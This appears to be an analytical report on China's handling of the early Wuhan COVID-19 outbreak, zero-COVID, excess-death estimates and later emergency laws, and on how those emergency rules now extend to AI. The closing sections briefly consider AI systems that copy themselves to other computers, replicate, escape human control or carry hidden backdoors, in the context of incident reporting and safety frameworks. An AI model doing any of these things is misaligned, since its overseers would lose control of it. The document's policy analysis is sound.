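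On 15 January China CDC began its highest-level emergency response internally. Health officials across the country received 63 pages of instructions on finding suspected cases, opening fever clinics and protecting staff, with a warning not to disclose them publicly. The same day Li Qun, the head of China CDC's emergency centre, told state television that the risk of sustained spread between people was low. He had just become leader of a group planning the emergency response.

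Xi made no public comment until 20 January. The Associated Press estimates that more than 3,000 people became infected in the meantime. Ray Yip, a former head of the US disease control agency's office in China, called the delay reasonable, saying officials were already taking the right measures privately. A Hong Kong epidemiologist said a false alarm could have made the public less willing to listen later. Daniel Mattingly, a political scientist at Yale, guessed that the leadership wanted to avoid disruption before the national political meetings in March.

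The memo shows that the central government was preparing for a pandemic while officials reassured the public, so its silence from 14 to 20 January was deliberate. The memo does not prove that the leaders knew how contagious the virus was. The secrecy also weakened the private measures that Yip praised, because residents had not been told of the danger and so could not avoid it. Beijing told Hubei to reduce large gatherings, but Wuhan gave away tickets to tourist attractions, and Hubei's leaders attended a holiday gala. On 18 January more than 40,000 households in one Wuhan neighbourhood held their annual banquet.

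### Zhong Nanshan and the closing of Wuhan

The commission sent a third group of experts to Wuhan on the evening of 18 January. Swaine thinks health officials in Beijing may have begun to distrust the optimistic local reports. Zhong Nanshan, a respiratory specialist whom many Chinese admired for his work against SARS, led the group. He did not trust local officials and had already asked doctors in Wuhan whether any hospital staff had caught the disease.

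The group visited a hospital and the city's disease control centre on 19 January and flew to Beijing that afternoon. In one day it reached a conclusion that earlier teams had not reached in more than two weeks. Zhong had private sources and enough prestige to contradict local leaders, but his task was also easier because wider testing had begun and confirmed cases were rising fast. On the same day, Wuhan and the National Health Commission each praised its own work and said it had acted under the other's leadership or responsibility. Yang told Peaple that each was preparing to blame the other.

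On the morning of 20 January the experts briefed the State Council, and one of them, Li Lanjuan, advised stopping people from entering or leaving Wuhan. That evening Zhong told journalists that the virus was spreading between people and had infected medical staff. Soon afterwards, state media published Xi's order to make controlling the disease a priority. *People's Daily*, the Party newspaper that officials read for signs of the leadership's priorities, first mentioned the outbreak on 21 January.

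Sun Chunlan arrived in Wuhan on 22 January with orders to close the city. At 2 am on 23 January the city announced that public transport would stop at 10 am and that residents could no longer leave. Wuhan had 11 million people, and millions had already left to visit their families for the Lunar New Year, which was two days away.

### Three explanations of the failure

Yang argues that the information existed but officials and experts filtered and misread it. When Wuhan's officials met on New Year's Eve, they already had clinical findings, patient interviews and several genetic sequences. They closed the market and started an emergency programme, but they gave too little weight to the possibility of spread between people and avoided any public mention of SARS. Cheng (2026), reviewing Yang's book *Wuhan*, stresses the organisational habits that let this mistake persist. Hospital managers and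 officials expected trouble if they reported bad news to their superiors, so few people challenged the assumption about the market.

This explains how competent scientists could be wrong without lying, but it is less clear how much of the misreading was innocent. A disease that came only from market animals was also the most convenient kind for city officials who wanted to keep the holiday trade, and people more easily believe what suits them.

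Lv and colleagues put more weight on the local control over emergencies that Beijing had strengthened after SARS. They propose giving health authorities binding power over reporting and connecting the network directly to hospitals' diagnostic records. They admit that this might fail if local leaders could still give orders and their superiors still judged them mainly on stability and growth.

One argument against the suspicion that Wuhan was hiding a leak from the Institute of Virology is that the institute belonged to a national academy, so city leaders had little reason to protect it. Officials who knew of a leak would also hardly have closed the market and required a link to it when identifying cases. This argument concerns what local officials believed and cannot settle where the virus came from. The power of local officials also does not explain why the National Health Commission restricted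 publication on 3 January or kept its own warning secret on 14 January.

Swaine judges the central government more favourably. It set up a leading group on 1 January, sent experts to Wuhan and acted forcefully once senior specialists confirmed the danger, much as its crisis procedures required. He finds no proof that officials deliberately covered up an outbreak they knew to be deadly and highly contagious. Strict criteria, the need for approval at every level and reluctance to disrupt the Lunar New Year holiday could account for most of the delay. Wuhan did not announce its first death until 11 January, which may also have made officials hesitant to act.

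Swaine relied almost entirely on open Chinese sources, which the authorities control, and he acknowledges that central officials repeated Wuhan's reassurances. The memo is compatible with his narrow conclusion, because Ma said only that spread between people was possible. But officials had enough evidence to order a national response and chose not to share it, which is concealment even if they were not certain.

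Each of the three accounts best explains a different part of the chronology. Local control over reporting explains most of what happened before the leak. The misreading that Yang describes matters most in early January, when several teams of experts had good evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. Neither explains the last six days well, because by then the central leadership had recognised the danger.

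### What the delay cost

Several groups have modelled how many infections earlier action would have prevented. *Transmission dynamics and control measures of COVID-19 outbreak in China* uses a model fitted to the reported cases, and estimates that starting control measures one week earlier would have prevented 57 percent of confirmed cases and deaths, and starting three weeks earlier 93 percent.

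Lai and colleagues had estimated a somewhat larger effect with an earlier model. The Associated Press reported, from a paper it did not name, that a warning a week earlier could have cut cases by up to two-thirds, and that figure probably comes from this model. According to *China's Fight Against COVID-19*, Lai and colleagues also estimated that there would have been 67 times as many cases by 29 February without any control measures.

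A third model, summarised in *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic*, predicted 40,991 cases by the end of April if measures had begun five days earlier and 351,874 if they had begun five days later. Starting ten days later raises the predicted total more than eightfold because each infected person was passing the virus to several others, so new infections multiplied from week to week.

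These results estimate the effect of timing alone, on the strong assumption that the same measures would have worked equally well on another date. Three weeks before the lockdown was 2 January, when officials in Wuhan knew of about 44 patients. No government would have closed a city of 11 million people on that evidence, so the 93 percent figure greatly overstates what honest reporting could have achieved.

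Acting one week earlier is more realistic, because that date falls two days after Ma's teleconference. Even then, Beijing might have warned the public without closing the city. Yang thinks a warning about a SARS-like virus would have led many people to wear masks and take precautions, because they remembered 2003. A warning alone would probably have prevented fewer infections than the models estimate for a full set of controls.

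The models also relied on poor data. In the one that produced the 57 percent estimate, the estimated number of infections early in the outbreak was 28 times the reported number. The concealment and narrow definitions that delayed the response therefore make it harder to calculate how much harm the delay caused.

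## Central command and mass mobilisation against COVID-19, 2020 to early 2023

Within a week of closing Wuhan, Beijing assembled a chain of command to run the response in the city and across the country. That system kept deaths from the virus very low for almost three years, but it made the policy hard to adjust when conditions changed.

### Who could give orders

On 20 January 2020 the State Council set up the first new body, a joint prevention and control mechanism that brought together 32 departments under Vice Premier Sun Chunlan. It coordinated ministries, sent out medical teams and allocated supplies, according to the government's white paper *Fighting Covid-19* (State Council Information Office, 2020). Officials also put the disease in Class B, the second of China's three legal categories, but authorised the stricter measures meant for Class A diseases such as plague.

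On 25 January 2020 Xi Jinping chaired a meeting of the Politburo Standing Committee that created a central leading group to decide national policy. Premier Li Keqiang headed the group, and Wang Huning, another Standing Committee member, was his deputy (gov.cn, *Leading virus control group presses for more control efforts*, 2020). On 2 February the group planned flexible working hours in some provinces and more medical supplies for Hubei (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Premier Li Keqiang Chairs Meeting of the Central Leading Group*, 2020). Three weeks later it decided that counties should apply different measures depending on their situation. The joint mechanism's working groups reported to the leading group.

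According to Swaine, this leading group was smaller than the SARS headquarters of 2003, its members had much higher Party rank, and it answered directly to the Standing Committee. It included propaganda officials but no health specialists or military officers.

A central guidance group, also under Sun, arrived in Wuhan on 27 January to supervise Hubei's leaders. Gov.cn reported that Sun told local departments to follow unified command with a "wartime mentality". Dotson (2020), in *Beijing Purges Wuhan*, describes a meeting on 10 February at which a member of the group told a district official that slow, disorganised work had left seriously ill people waiting for treatment. *People's Daily* published the rebuke. Dotson thinks the group was an ad hoc collection of national officials rather than a formal organisation. If so, its power came mainly from Sun's seat in the Politburo and from the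 discipline inspectors the Party had also sent to Hubei.

Xi headed neither group but could overrule both through the Standing Committee. On 28 January he told the head of the WHO that he was "personally commanding" the response, although he did not appear in public until 10 February. On 23 February he addressed officials in every county and military regiment by video. The guidance group needed his approval to leave Hubei and left on 27 April, according to Xinhua's *Central guiding group overseeing COVID-19 epidemic control leaves Hubei* (2020). This arrangement let Xi claim credit for the campaign while Li and Sun answered for its daily problems.

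### Doctors, hospitals and neighbourhood guards

Between 24 January and 8 March 2020, the government sent 346 medical teams with 42,600 workers to Hubei, according to China Daily's *Highlights from white paper on China's fight against COVID-19*. The military sent more than 4,000 medical staff, over three times as many as it assigned to Beijing's SARS hospitals in 2003. Swaine cites a figure of more than 10,000 military personnel, which may include support troops.

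Builders put up two large hospitals in Wuhan within days, which CGTN's *COVID-19 white paper* (2020) calls a miracle. One, Huoshenshan, received its first 1,400 military staff on 4 February, two days after builders finished it. Workers also turned sports halls and exhibition centres into 16 temporary hospitals for people with mild symptoms, so that they would not infect their families.

Central control of supplies worked less well. Beijing warned local officials not to interfere with the distribution of medical goods, but bottlenecks and shortages followed, and the authorities punished people in the Hubei Red Cross for corruption.

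Elsewhere, the campaign depended on neighbourhood committees. Many cities already divided neighbourhoods into small "grids", each with someone assigned to watch it. By the government's count, about four million community workers guarded gates, checked temperatures and delivered food. In February, Hangzhou introduced a health code, a phone app that gave each resident a green, yellow or red rating based on travel, contacts and reported symptoms. Other cities copied it, and people soon needed a green code to board a train or enter a shop.

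Death records show that the virus caused no wave of deaths outside Hubei. *Excess mortality in Wuhan city and other parts of China* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used registries covering more than 300 million people. From January to March 2020, the death rate in three Wuhan districts was 56 percent higher than expected from earlier years. Outside Hubei it was 6 percent lower than expected, a difference that could be due to chance, and deaths from pneumonia fell by almost half. Most of the researchers worked for disease control agencies, which had an interest in a good result. But they also reported that Wuhan had 5,954 more deaths than in the same months of 2019, well above the city's official COVID-19 toll of about 3,870.

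### Who lost their posts in Hubei

Beijing began removing local officials while the epidemic was still growing. On 11 February the two heads of Hubei's health commission lost their posts. Two days later the Party replaced the top leaders of the province and its capital:

| Post | Removed | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Party secretary of Hubei | Jiang Chaoliang | Ying Yong, mayor of Shanghai |
| Party secretary of Wuhan | Ma Guoqiang | Wang Zhonglin, Party secretary of Jinan |

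Caixin's *Latest Surge of Infections Drives Beijing to Oust Top Hubei Party Officials* (2020) describes these removals as part of a nationwide campaign to discipline officials who had mishandled the outbreak. According to China Daily, the official who announced the change in Hubei said only that it met the needs of epidemic control and the province's leadership.

Both replacements had worked in the police and legal system (*Politics of China's COVID 19 crisis mgt*, 2020), and Ying had worked closely with Xi in Zhejiang province (Malay Mail, 2020). The guidance group's deputy head, Chen Yixin, was a senior official of the Party commission that oversees the police and courts. These choices suggest that Beijing feared unrest as well as the disease, particularly after the uproar over Li Wenliang's death. Zhou (2020) writes in *China's personnel reshuffle in the COVID 19 epidemic* that Beijing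 also wanted to look responsible to other countries.

Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, was still in office at the end of February. On 27 January he had admitted that the city released information too late and offered to resign, but he also said that national rules had restricted what he could disclose. Dotson thinks his claim about the rules was probably true. Dismissing Zhou might have drawn more attention to it, though Beijing never gave that as a reason for keeping him.

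No central official seems to have been punished, even though the National Health Commission had repeated Wuhan's reassurances and kept its own warning secret. After SARS, Politburo members also kept their posts, but the health minister lost his.

Xi accused some local officials of "formalism and bureaucracy" in a speech on 3 February, which the Party published within two weeks. He later acknowledged "obvious shortcomings" in the country's response. Yang argues that Xi presented the shortcomings as gaps in laws, institutions and technical capacity, and so drew attention away from the political pressures that had kept bad news from reaching higher levels of government.

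The people who took over were later promoted. Chen became minister of state security in 2022, and Ying became China's chief prosecutor in 2023. Officials could see that joining a successful emergency response helped a career, whereas police had reprimanded Li Wenliang for his early warning.

### Punishing officials for new outbreaks

Wuhan reopened in April 2020. China then adopted zero-COVID, a policy that aimed to stop every outbreak through testing, contact tracing, quarantine and local lockdowns. The leadership was proud of the policy's results in 2020, and Xi celebrated them at a grand ceremony in September.

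Superiors now punished officials for letting the virus spread. In April 2021 they removed the Party secretary of Ruili, a city on the Myanmar border, after repeated outbreaks. That December, discipline inspectors punished 26 officials in Xi'an as the city of 13 million went into lockdown. An official could lose their job for closing a district too late, whereas closing it unnecessarily would bring complaints from residents. Mass testing also made infections difficult to hide, so the safest choice for officials was usually to impose more restrictions.

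The same fear affected hospitals. On 1 January 2022 staff at a Xi'an hospital turned away a woman who was eight months pregnant because her COVID-19 test had expired, and she lost the baby. The authorities then punished the hospital's managers for enforcing the rules too rigidly.

If Beijing ordered officials to prevent any repeat of an AI accident, it could create similar incentives. Local regulators would have good reason to shut down harmless AI services along with dangerous ones, and companies would find it hard to challenge the order while Xi publicly supported it.

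### Shanghai, the protests and the sudden exit

The Omicron variant spread much faster than the original virus, so zero-COVID became more expensive and less effective. Shanghai had tried to contain infections by closing only small areas. On 26 March 2022 Wu Fan, a member of the city's expert team, said Shanghai could not lock down because it was too important to the economy. Two days later the authorities began locking down the city one half at a time, and by early April most of its 25 million residents were confined to their homes.

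Sun Chunlan went to Shanghai and insisted on zero-COVID, and the central government sent thousands of medical workers. During the lockdown, which lasted about two months, many residents struggled to get food or treatment for other illnesses. Officials separated some infected children from their parents until public anger forced them to relax the rule.

The leadership kept to zero-COVID despite the Shanghai lockdown. On 5 May the Standing Committee ordered the Party to fight any words or actions that distorted, doubted or rejected the policy. Five days later the head of WHO called zero-COVID unsustainable, and Chinese censors removed his remarks from social media. Carrying out this damaging central policy evidently did not harm the career of Shanghai's Party secretary, Li Qiang, who rose to second place in the Party that October and became premier in March 2023.

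On 24 November a fire in an apartment building killed ten people in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, where residents had lived under restrictions for more than three months. Many people believed that COVID-19 barriers had delayed firefighters or trapped residents, but officials denied this. Protests followed in Shanghai, Beijing, Wuhan and other cities. Demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper to mock censorship, and some called for Xi to step down.

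Beijing ended most restrictions on 7 December. The protests probably sped up the change, but they did not start it. The government had already eased the rules slightly on 11 November, almost two weeks before the fire (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2023, *Estimate of COVID-19 Deaths, China, December 2022–February 2023*).

The virus was also getting past the controls. *Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Huang, Li and Yin, 2023) uses internet searches about funerals to estimate roughly 89,000 more deaths than normal in October and 102,000 in November. These monthly figures are uncertain because news of prominent deaths can also prompt such searches. But if they are even roughly right, zero-COVID was failing before the government abandoned it. Economic growth had also fallen well short of the official target.

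About nine in ten people caught the virus between mid-December and mid-January. Crowds filled hospitals and funeral homes, and pharmacies ran out of fever medicine. The government had planned lockdowns down to individual apartment blocks but had made few visible preparations for ending them.

### Counting the dead

China CDC reported about 81,000 COVID-19 deaths in hospitals between 9 December 2022 and 30 January 2023, which left out people who died at home. Li (2025), in *Sex- and age-specific differences in excess mortality in China*, cites a WHO official's complaint that China's definition of a COVID-19 death was "extremely narrow" because it required respiratory failure.

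Researchers instead estimated excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times. Fung, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID*, reviewed seven such studies. The four national estimates ranged from 0.71 million to 1.87 million deaths, or 9 to 23 times the official hospital count. None of these four studies had access to national death records, so they had to estimate both actual and expected deaths.

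Huang and colleagues counted searches on Baidu, China's main search engine, for six terms such as "cremation" and "mortuary house". They assumed that deaths rose by the same percentage as searches:

extra deaths per day = normal deaths per day × (searches − normal searches) ÷ normal searches

If a province normally had 1,000 deaths a day and searches rose by 30 percent, the estimate would be 300 extra deaths a day. This assumes that deaths rise in proportion to searches. Records from 2011 to 2017 support that assumption, since deaths rose by about 1 percent for each 1 percent rise in searches, but the pandemic may have changed how people searched.

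*Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) started with obituaries from three universities in Beijing and Harbin. Deaths at the two Beijing universities were about five times the expected number in December 2022. The researchers compared this rise with the rise in searches for funeral terms in the same places, then used searches elsewhere to estimate deaths in other provinces. Their national figure depends on about 200 deaths among university staff, who were older than the general population but better off.

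For *Excess deaths in China during SARS-CoV-2 viral waves in 2022–2023*, Jha, Brown and colleagues (2024) surveyed 8,004 adults about deaths in their families. They found about 50 deaths among people aged 60 or over in December 2022 and January 2023, compared with an expected 24. About 675,000 people in that age group normally died each month in China, so a doubling for two months meant 1.35 million extra deaths. A few unreported or misdated deaths in the survey could change this estimate considerably.

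| Study | Main evidence | Estimate | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Funeral searches | 0.71 million excess deaths | None |
| Raphson and Lipsitch, reviewed by Fung and colleagues | Obituaries from academic institutions | 0.92 million excess deaths, cities only | 0.43 to 1.45 million |
| Jha and colleagues | Family survey | 1.35 million excess deaths, age 60 and over | None |
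| Du and colleagues | Model of the virus's spread | 1.41 million COVID-19 deaths | 1.14 to 1.73 million |
| Xiao and colleagues | Obituaries and funeral searches | 1.87 million excess deaths, age 30 and over | 0.71 to 4.43 million |

Li used official yearbooks and reached a very different result. After adjusting for the ageing population, Li found fewer deaths than expected, even in the years that included the wave. But a short wave can be hard to see in yearly figures, particularly if it fell across two calendar years, and the official data may be incomplete.

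The best direct evidence comes from two Chinese studies of death registers in Shanghai, which Fung and colleagues rated as much less prone to bias than the other studies. Deaths exceeded the expected number by 154 percent in one town and 174 percent in one district. Xiao and colleagues, who did not use these registers, had estimated 176 percent for Shanghai as a whole. The similar results support their method for one wealthy city, but not necessarily for rural provinces.

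Deaths at home also cannot fully explain the gap between the narrow official count and the national estimates. About a quarter of deaths in China normally happen in hospitals. If that was true of COVID-19 deaths, 81,000 hospital deaths would imply about 324,000 in total, less than half the lowest national estimate. It seems more likely than not that the true toll was more than one million. China could settle the question with the registries that Liu and colleagues used to study early 2020, but it has not published comparable results for this wave.

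### Lives saved and corrections delayed

Huang and colleagues also estimated that China had 1.48 million fewer deaths than normal during the 35 months before the exit. Subtracting the deaths that followed the exit left about 767,000 lives saved. Some of this benefit came from people staying at home, which reduced road accidents and infections other than COVID-19.

In another way, the calculation understates what mobilisation achieved, because it compares the zero-COVID years with ordinary years. Without controls, the virus would have spread through an unvaccinated population. There is therefore strong evidence that mobilisation saved many lives in 2020 and 2021, though the exact number is unknown.

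The policy is much harder to defend after vaccines became available. A billion people had received two doses by September 2021, but Chinese vaccines worked less well against Omicron, and many older people had not had a third dose. The government did not approve foreign mRNA vaccines for its own citizens. In May 2022, Cai and colleagues projected 1.55 million deaths if China reopened without enough protection, and explained how it could reopen in stages. The leadership had seven months to act on such advice before China reopened in December.

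Many people would still have died in a gradual exit, because few had any immunity from earlier infection. But vaccinating more older people, stockpiling medicine and reopening outside winter would probably have reduced the number of deaths. Officials had little incentive to prepare for an exit while the Party treated doubts about zero-COVID as disloyalty.

Yang finds a similar delay in legal reform. The health commission published a draft revision of the infectious diseases law in October 2020, but the legislature did not pass a new version until 2025. A crowded legislative programme and constantly changing COVID-19 rules explain part of the delay. Yang also blames a political climate in which the leadership wanted to celebrate its success more than examine what had gone wrong in Wuhan.

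### What outlasted the emergency

The guidance group had been temporary, and the legal basis for mass quarantine ended on 8 January 2023, when China stopped applying Class A measures to COVID-19. The response also produced a more permanent body, the National Disease Control and Prevention Administration, which opened in May 2021 under the National Health Commission. It leads local disease control centres in technical matters and has 170 administrative staff. Local governments were slow to set up matching offices because they were busy enforcing zero-COVID, and Hubei's opened only in May 2023. Yang concludes that the new agency strengthened Beijing's line of command but left local leaders' authority in place.

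The health codes showed how easily officials could repurpose an emergency tool. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou gave red codes to 1,317 depositors at failing rural banks, many of whom wanted to travel to the city to protest. The authorities punished five officials after a public outcry. The national travel-tracking app closed in December 2022, and the city of Wuxi said it had deleted more than a billion pieces of personal data. Shanghai kept its code as an app for bus fares and other public services.

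Neighbourhood grids existed before the pandemic and remain in use. Health surveillance has become broader than it was under zero-COVID. Rules issued in December 2025 require monitoring of fever-clinic visits, online drug sales and public opinion as well as confirmed cases. In February 2026 the disease control agency introduced rewards for the first people to report a major outbreak. These measures could alert Beijing to an outbreak even if a hospital's managers wanted to hide it, but they also give the authorities more ways to watch what people buy and say.

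## Emergency rules after COVID-19 and their extension to AI, 2023 to 2026

In April 2020 China's legislature planned to write or revise 17 laws by the end of 2021 to prepare for the next epidemic. Yang records that the most important ones took much longer. A revised Emergency Response Law took effect in November 2024, a revised law on infectious diseases in September 2025, and a new Public Health Emergency Response Law in November 2025. Meanwhile, Beijing began planning for emergencies caused by AI, with the same four phases it uses for floods and epidemics.

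### Acting before the cause is known

The Emergency Response Law covers emergencies in general, so it would probably apply to a fatal AI accident as well as to an epidemic. The 2007 version prohibited officials from delaying, falsifying or concealing reports. The revised version also prohibits them from telling others to do so and from obstructing anyone who reports. A city leader who ordered a hospital to hold back cases would now break the law even if he never signed a false report himself.

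The revised infectious diseases law addresses the hesitation in Wuhan. In January 2020 officials had no firm legal basis for the strictest controls until the State Council on 20 January added the new disease to the official list. They may now apply Class A measures to an outbreak of unknown cause. Yang considers this perhaps the most direct legal correction of what went wrong in Wuhan. A revised border quarantine law, in force since January 2025, also covers unexplained diseases at ports of entry.

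The Public Health Emergency Response Law brings together rules on reporting, command and public warnings that had been scattered across several laws and the SARS-era regulations. During its drafting, legislators highlighted a mechanism to protect people from liability for what they report. This mechanism should protect a doctor who sends the authorities an honest report that turns out to be wrong, though it is less clear that it would protect someone like Li Wenliang, who warned former classmates in a private chat.

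The disease control agency has also made it easier for the public to report. In November 2025 it told provinces to accept tips about possible outbreaks through telephone hotlines, websites and WeChat. In February 2026 it introduced rewards for both the institutions and the staff who first report a major outbreak. Hospital managers can now gain by reporting early, whereas earlier rules mostly relied on the threat of punishment for concealment.

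### Yang's qualified yes

Yang gives "a qualified yes" to the question of whether China will respond better to the next new disease, partly because news of an outbreak can now reach Beijing by more routes. Guidance from August 2024 describes a "multi-trigger" system, in which case reports, laboratory results, tests on animals and tips from the public can each raise an alarm. A single hospital or city would find it harder to block all of them.

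Local agencies have also practised for a situation more like the one in Wuhan. The 2019 exercises simulated a virus arriving from abroad, but in 2024 national officials asked local health authorities to prioritise drills on clusters of pneumonia with no known cause.

Yang doubts that the reforms will help much in the first days of an outbreak. The new laws prohibit concealment, but they leave local leaders in charge and do not stop bad news from harming their careers. The public health emergency law puts Party committees in the lead. Yang therefore expects the reforms to help most in the middle and later stages, once the centre has decided that a threat is serious.

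No major outbreak has tested these rules, and China also looked well prepared in 2019. The case for improvement rests partly on better technology, although local officials in Wuhan bypassed the technology they had. It also rests on legal protection and rewards, which change what a doctor or hospital can expect after reporting but change much less for the city leaders above them.

### How AI joined the list of emergencies

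China added AI to its emergency system with the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025, jointly issued by the Party's Central Committee and the State Council. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) notes that the plan lists "artificial intelligence security" among the areas that need monitoring and prevention, next to earthquakes and infectious diseases. In April 2025 Xi told a Politburo study session that China should set up systems for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response. In a later white paper on national security, the State Council promised a "rapid, effective response" to risks from new technologies such as AI.

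Zhang and colleagues take the list as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering the possibility of AI catastrophes. That is plausible, but we cannot tell from an entry on a list how large an accident officials have in mind.

The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, published in March 2026, repeats Xi's three elements almost word for word. Five-year plans shape budgets and officials' priorities, so ministries now have a reason to work on AI emergencies. But the plan gives no concrete example of an AI risk that resembles an earthquake or an epidemic. Its only concrete examples are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter article about that year's legislative session.

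The same article describes a proposal by Miao Wei, a former industry minister, for an AI emergency mechanism that would involve several departments and regular drills. His proposal suggests that no such mechanism was working in March 2026, or none that he considered adequate. As of December 2026, China does not appear to have published a dedicated national emergency plan for AI like those it has for nuclear accidents and telecommunications failures, though an unpublished plan may exist.

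### TC260's guide to AI emergencies

The most detailed public instructions come from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. In December 2024 it released a draft guide to emergencies in generative AI services, which produce text, images, computer code and similar material. It allowed two weeks for public comment and adopted the final version in September 2025. The guide is for companies that provide these services and for the government departments that handle their incidents.

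It sorts incidents into ten categories. Lexis China's *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025) explains that these follow a 2023 national standard for cybersecurity incidents, whose categories are:

1. Malicious software
2. Network attacks
3. Data security, such as leaks
4. Information content, such as banned or false material
5. Failures of equipment or facilities
6. Violations of operating rules
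7. Security weaknesses that have not yet caused harm
8. Abnormal behaviour, meaning irregular access or traffic
9. Events beyond anyone's control, such as natural disasters
10. Other incidents

The list was designed for computer networks, so it has no separate category for an AI system that escapes human control. A company could report such an event as abnormal behaviour or under "other", so the categories do not exclude it the way Wuhan's case definition excluded patients with no link to the market. But staff look first for the incidents their instructions describe. The title of Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) indicates that the research firm considers content control the guide's main purpose.

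The guide also has four levels of severity: especially serious (Level 1), serious (Level 2), relatively serious (Level 3) and ordinary (Level 4). The level depends on how important the affected service and data are and how badly the incident harms the business and society, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). Providers should report incidents at Levels 1 to 3 immediately and can use routine reporting for Level 4.

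This gives companies a reason to choose Level 4. Coal mines that understated their deaths usually reported just few enough to put the accident one class lower. An AI company would have more room to argue, because harm to society is harder to measure than deaths.

The table lists a provider's main tasks in each phase. It is based on Zhang and colleagues and on *China*, a summary by Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation.

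| Phase | What the provider should do |
|---|---|
| Preparation | Write response plans for each category and level of incident; form a response team; train staff and hold drills; maintain keyword lists and a database of known risks; protect data and secure systems against attack; arrange outside help |
| Monitoring and early warning | Decide what to monitor; check the model's inputs and outputs automatically in real time; analyse the data and set up automatic alerts |
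| Response | Assess the incident and its level; report it; activate the plan; investigate and deal with the cause; restore the service and test it |
| Review and improvement | Evaluate the response; run simulations; record the lessons and update the plans |

The guide's instructions are sensible for a chatbot that leaks data or starts producing banned material, because the provider can see what the model is doing, switch it off and test it before restoring it. The guide would be less useful if a model had already copied itself to another company's computers, because the original provider could no longer switch it off alone.

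The guide implements the Interim Measures for generative AI, binding rules that took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public. The guide therefore largely does not cover a company's internal research, or driverless taxis unless they use such a service.

### Four hours to report

Separate CAC measures, which took effect on 1 November 2025, set binding deadlines for reporting cybersecurity incidents. They apply to companies and public bodies that run networks or provide online services in China, and cover incidents at the three highest levels of severity. An incident qualifies if, for example, it leaks the personal data of more than a million people or causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000).

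| Who has the incident | First report | Relay to national authorities for the two highest levels |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid | Within one hour, to its sector's regulator and the police | Within another half hour |
| Central Party or government department | Within two hours, to the department's own cybersecurity office | Within another hour |
| Other operators, including most AI companies | Within four hours, to the provincial CAC office | Within another hour |

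On paper, a serious incident at an AI company should therefore reach Beijing within five hours of its discovery. Wuhan's hospitals also had to report within hours. As happened there, the first report normally goes to an office that answers to local Party leaders, who may have supported the company. Companies and individuals can bypass the province by reporting through the CAC's national hotline or website.

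The measures allow regulators to reduce or waive penalties for a company that took reasonable precautions, followed its emergency plan and reported promptly. This gives companies a better incentive to report than mine managers had. But the leniency does not cover an engineer who reports against management's wishes, who also lacks the kind of immunity that legislators discussed for health workers.

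Some foreign AI laws allow more time to report incidents than China's rules do, but they define incidents differently. Zhang and colleagues report that California gives large AI developers 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. California's law explicitly covers models that might evade their developer's control. Under China's rules, a model that copied itself within a company's own network without leaking data or causing losses might not reach the level that triggers a reporting deadline.

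### Loss of control in the safety frameworks

Chinese officials discuss that danger more openly in TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists AI risks and recommends ways to reduce them. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces changes in the framework's wording. The first version, in September 2024, did not rule out a future AI obtaining resources by itself, replicating itself, becoming self-aware and competing with humans for control. Version 2.0, a year later, added that this could follow a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, and made "preventing loss of control" a principle of AI governance. An expert commentary on the CAC's website explained that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

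*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing official concern about loss of control and about the abuse of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Version 2.0 also warned that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

TC260 released version 3.0 of its framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) says the committee prepared it under the CAC's guidance with research institutes and companies. The framework's preface no longer presents the danger as entirely in the future. According to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and people need to watch whether its speed and direction will exceed their ability to predict and control it.

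The new version also has a long appendix on AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, explained the reason in a state television interview, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). He said that earlier digital technology mostly brought events in the physical world online, whereas an agent's online actions can now affect the physical world.

The CAC and other departments had already issued guidelines on agents in May 2026, which list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Under them, developers should improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over decisions an agent makes by itself. Users may find it hard to keep that control in an emergency, because an agent can take many actions before a person has reviewed the first.

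Version 3.0 expects companies to build safety into every stage from design to withdrawal and to have procedures for handling emergencies. But in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, said China still lacked adequate routine testing for corrupted training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards. Without such testing, companies may fail to find a backdoor and so be unable to report it.

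### What companies must obey

The frameworks and the emergency guide are not law. In a January 2026 draft of another guide, TC260's secretariat describes such documents as technical papers that publicise standards and offer practical guidance. Wen called version 3.0 a yardstick that regulators could use to judge a company, so ignoring it carries some risk even without a legal penalty.

| Document | Status | What it adds for AI emergencies |
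|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures (2023) | Binding | Registration and safety assessment for public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people |
| National Emergency Response Plan (2025) | Official plan for Party and government bodies | AI security on the list of areas to monitor |
| Cybersecurity incident measures (2025) | Binding | Deadlines of one to four hours |
| TC260 emergency guide (2025) | Guidance | Categories, levels and tasks for each phase |
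| Basic safety standard for generative AI (2025) | Recommended, but used in assessments before release | Tests for 31 risks and a plan for emergencies |
| Cybersecurity Law, amended in 2025 | Binding | General language on monitoring and assessing AI risks |
| Guidelines on AI agents (2026) | Policy guidelines | Detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour |
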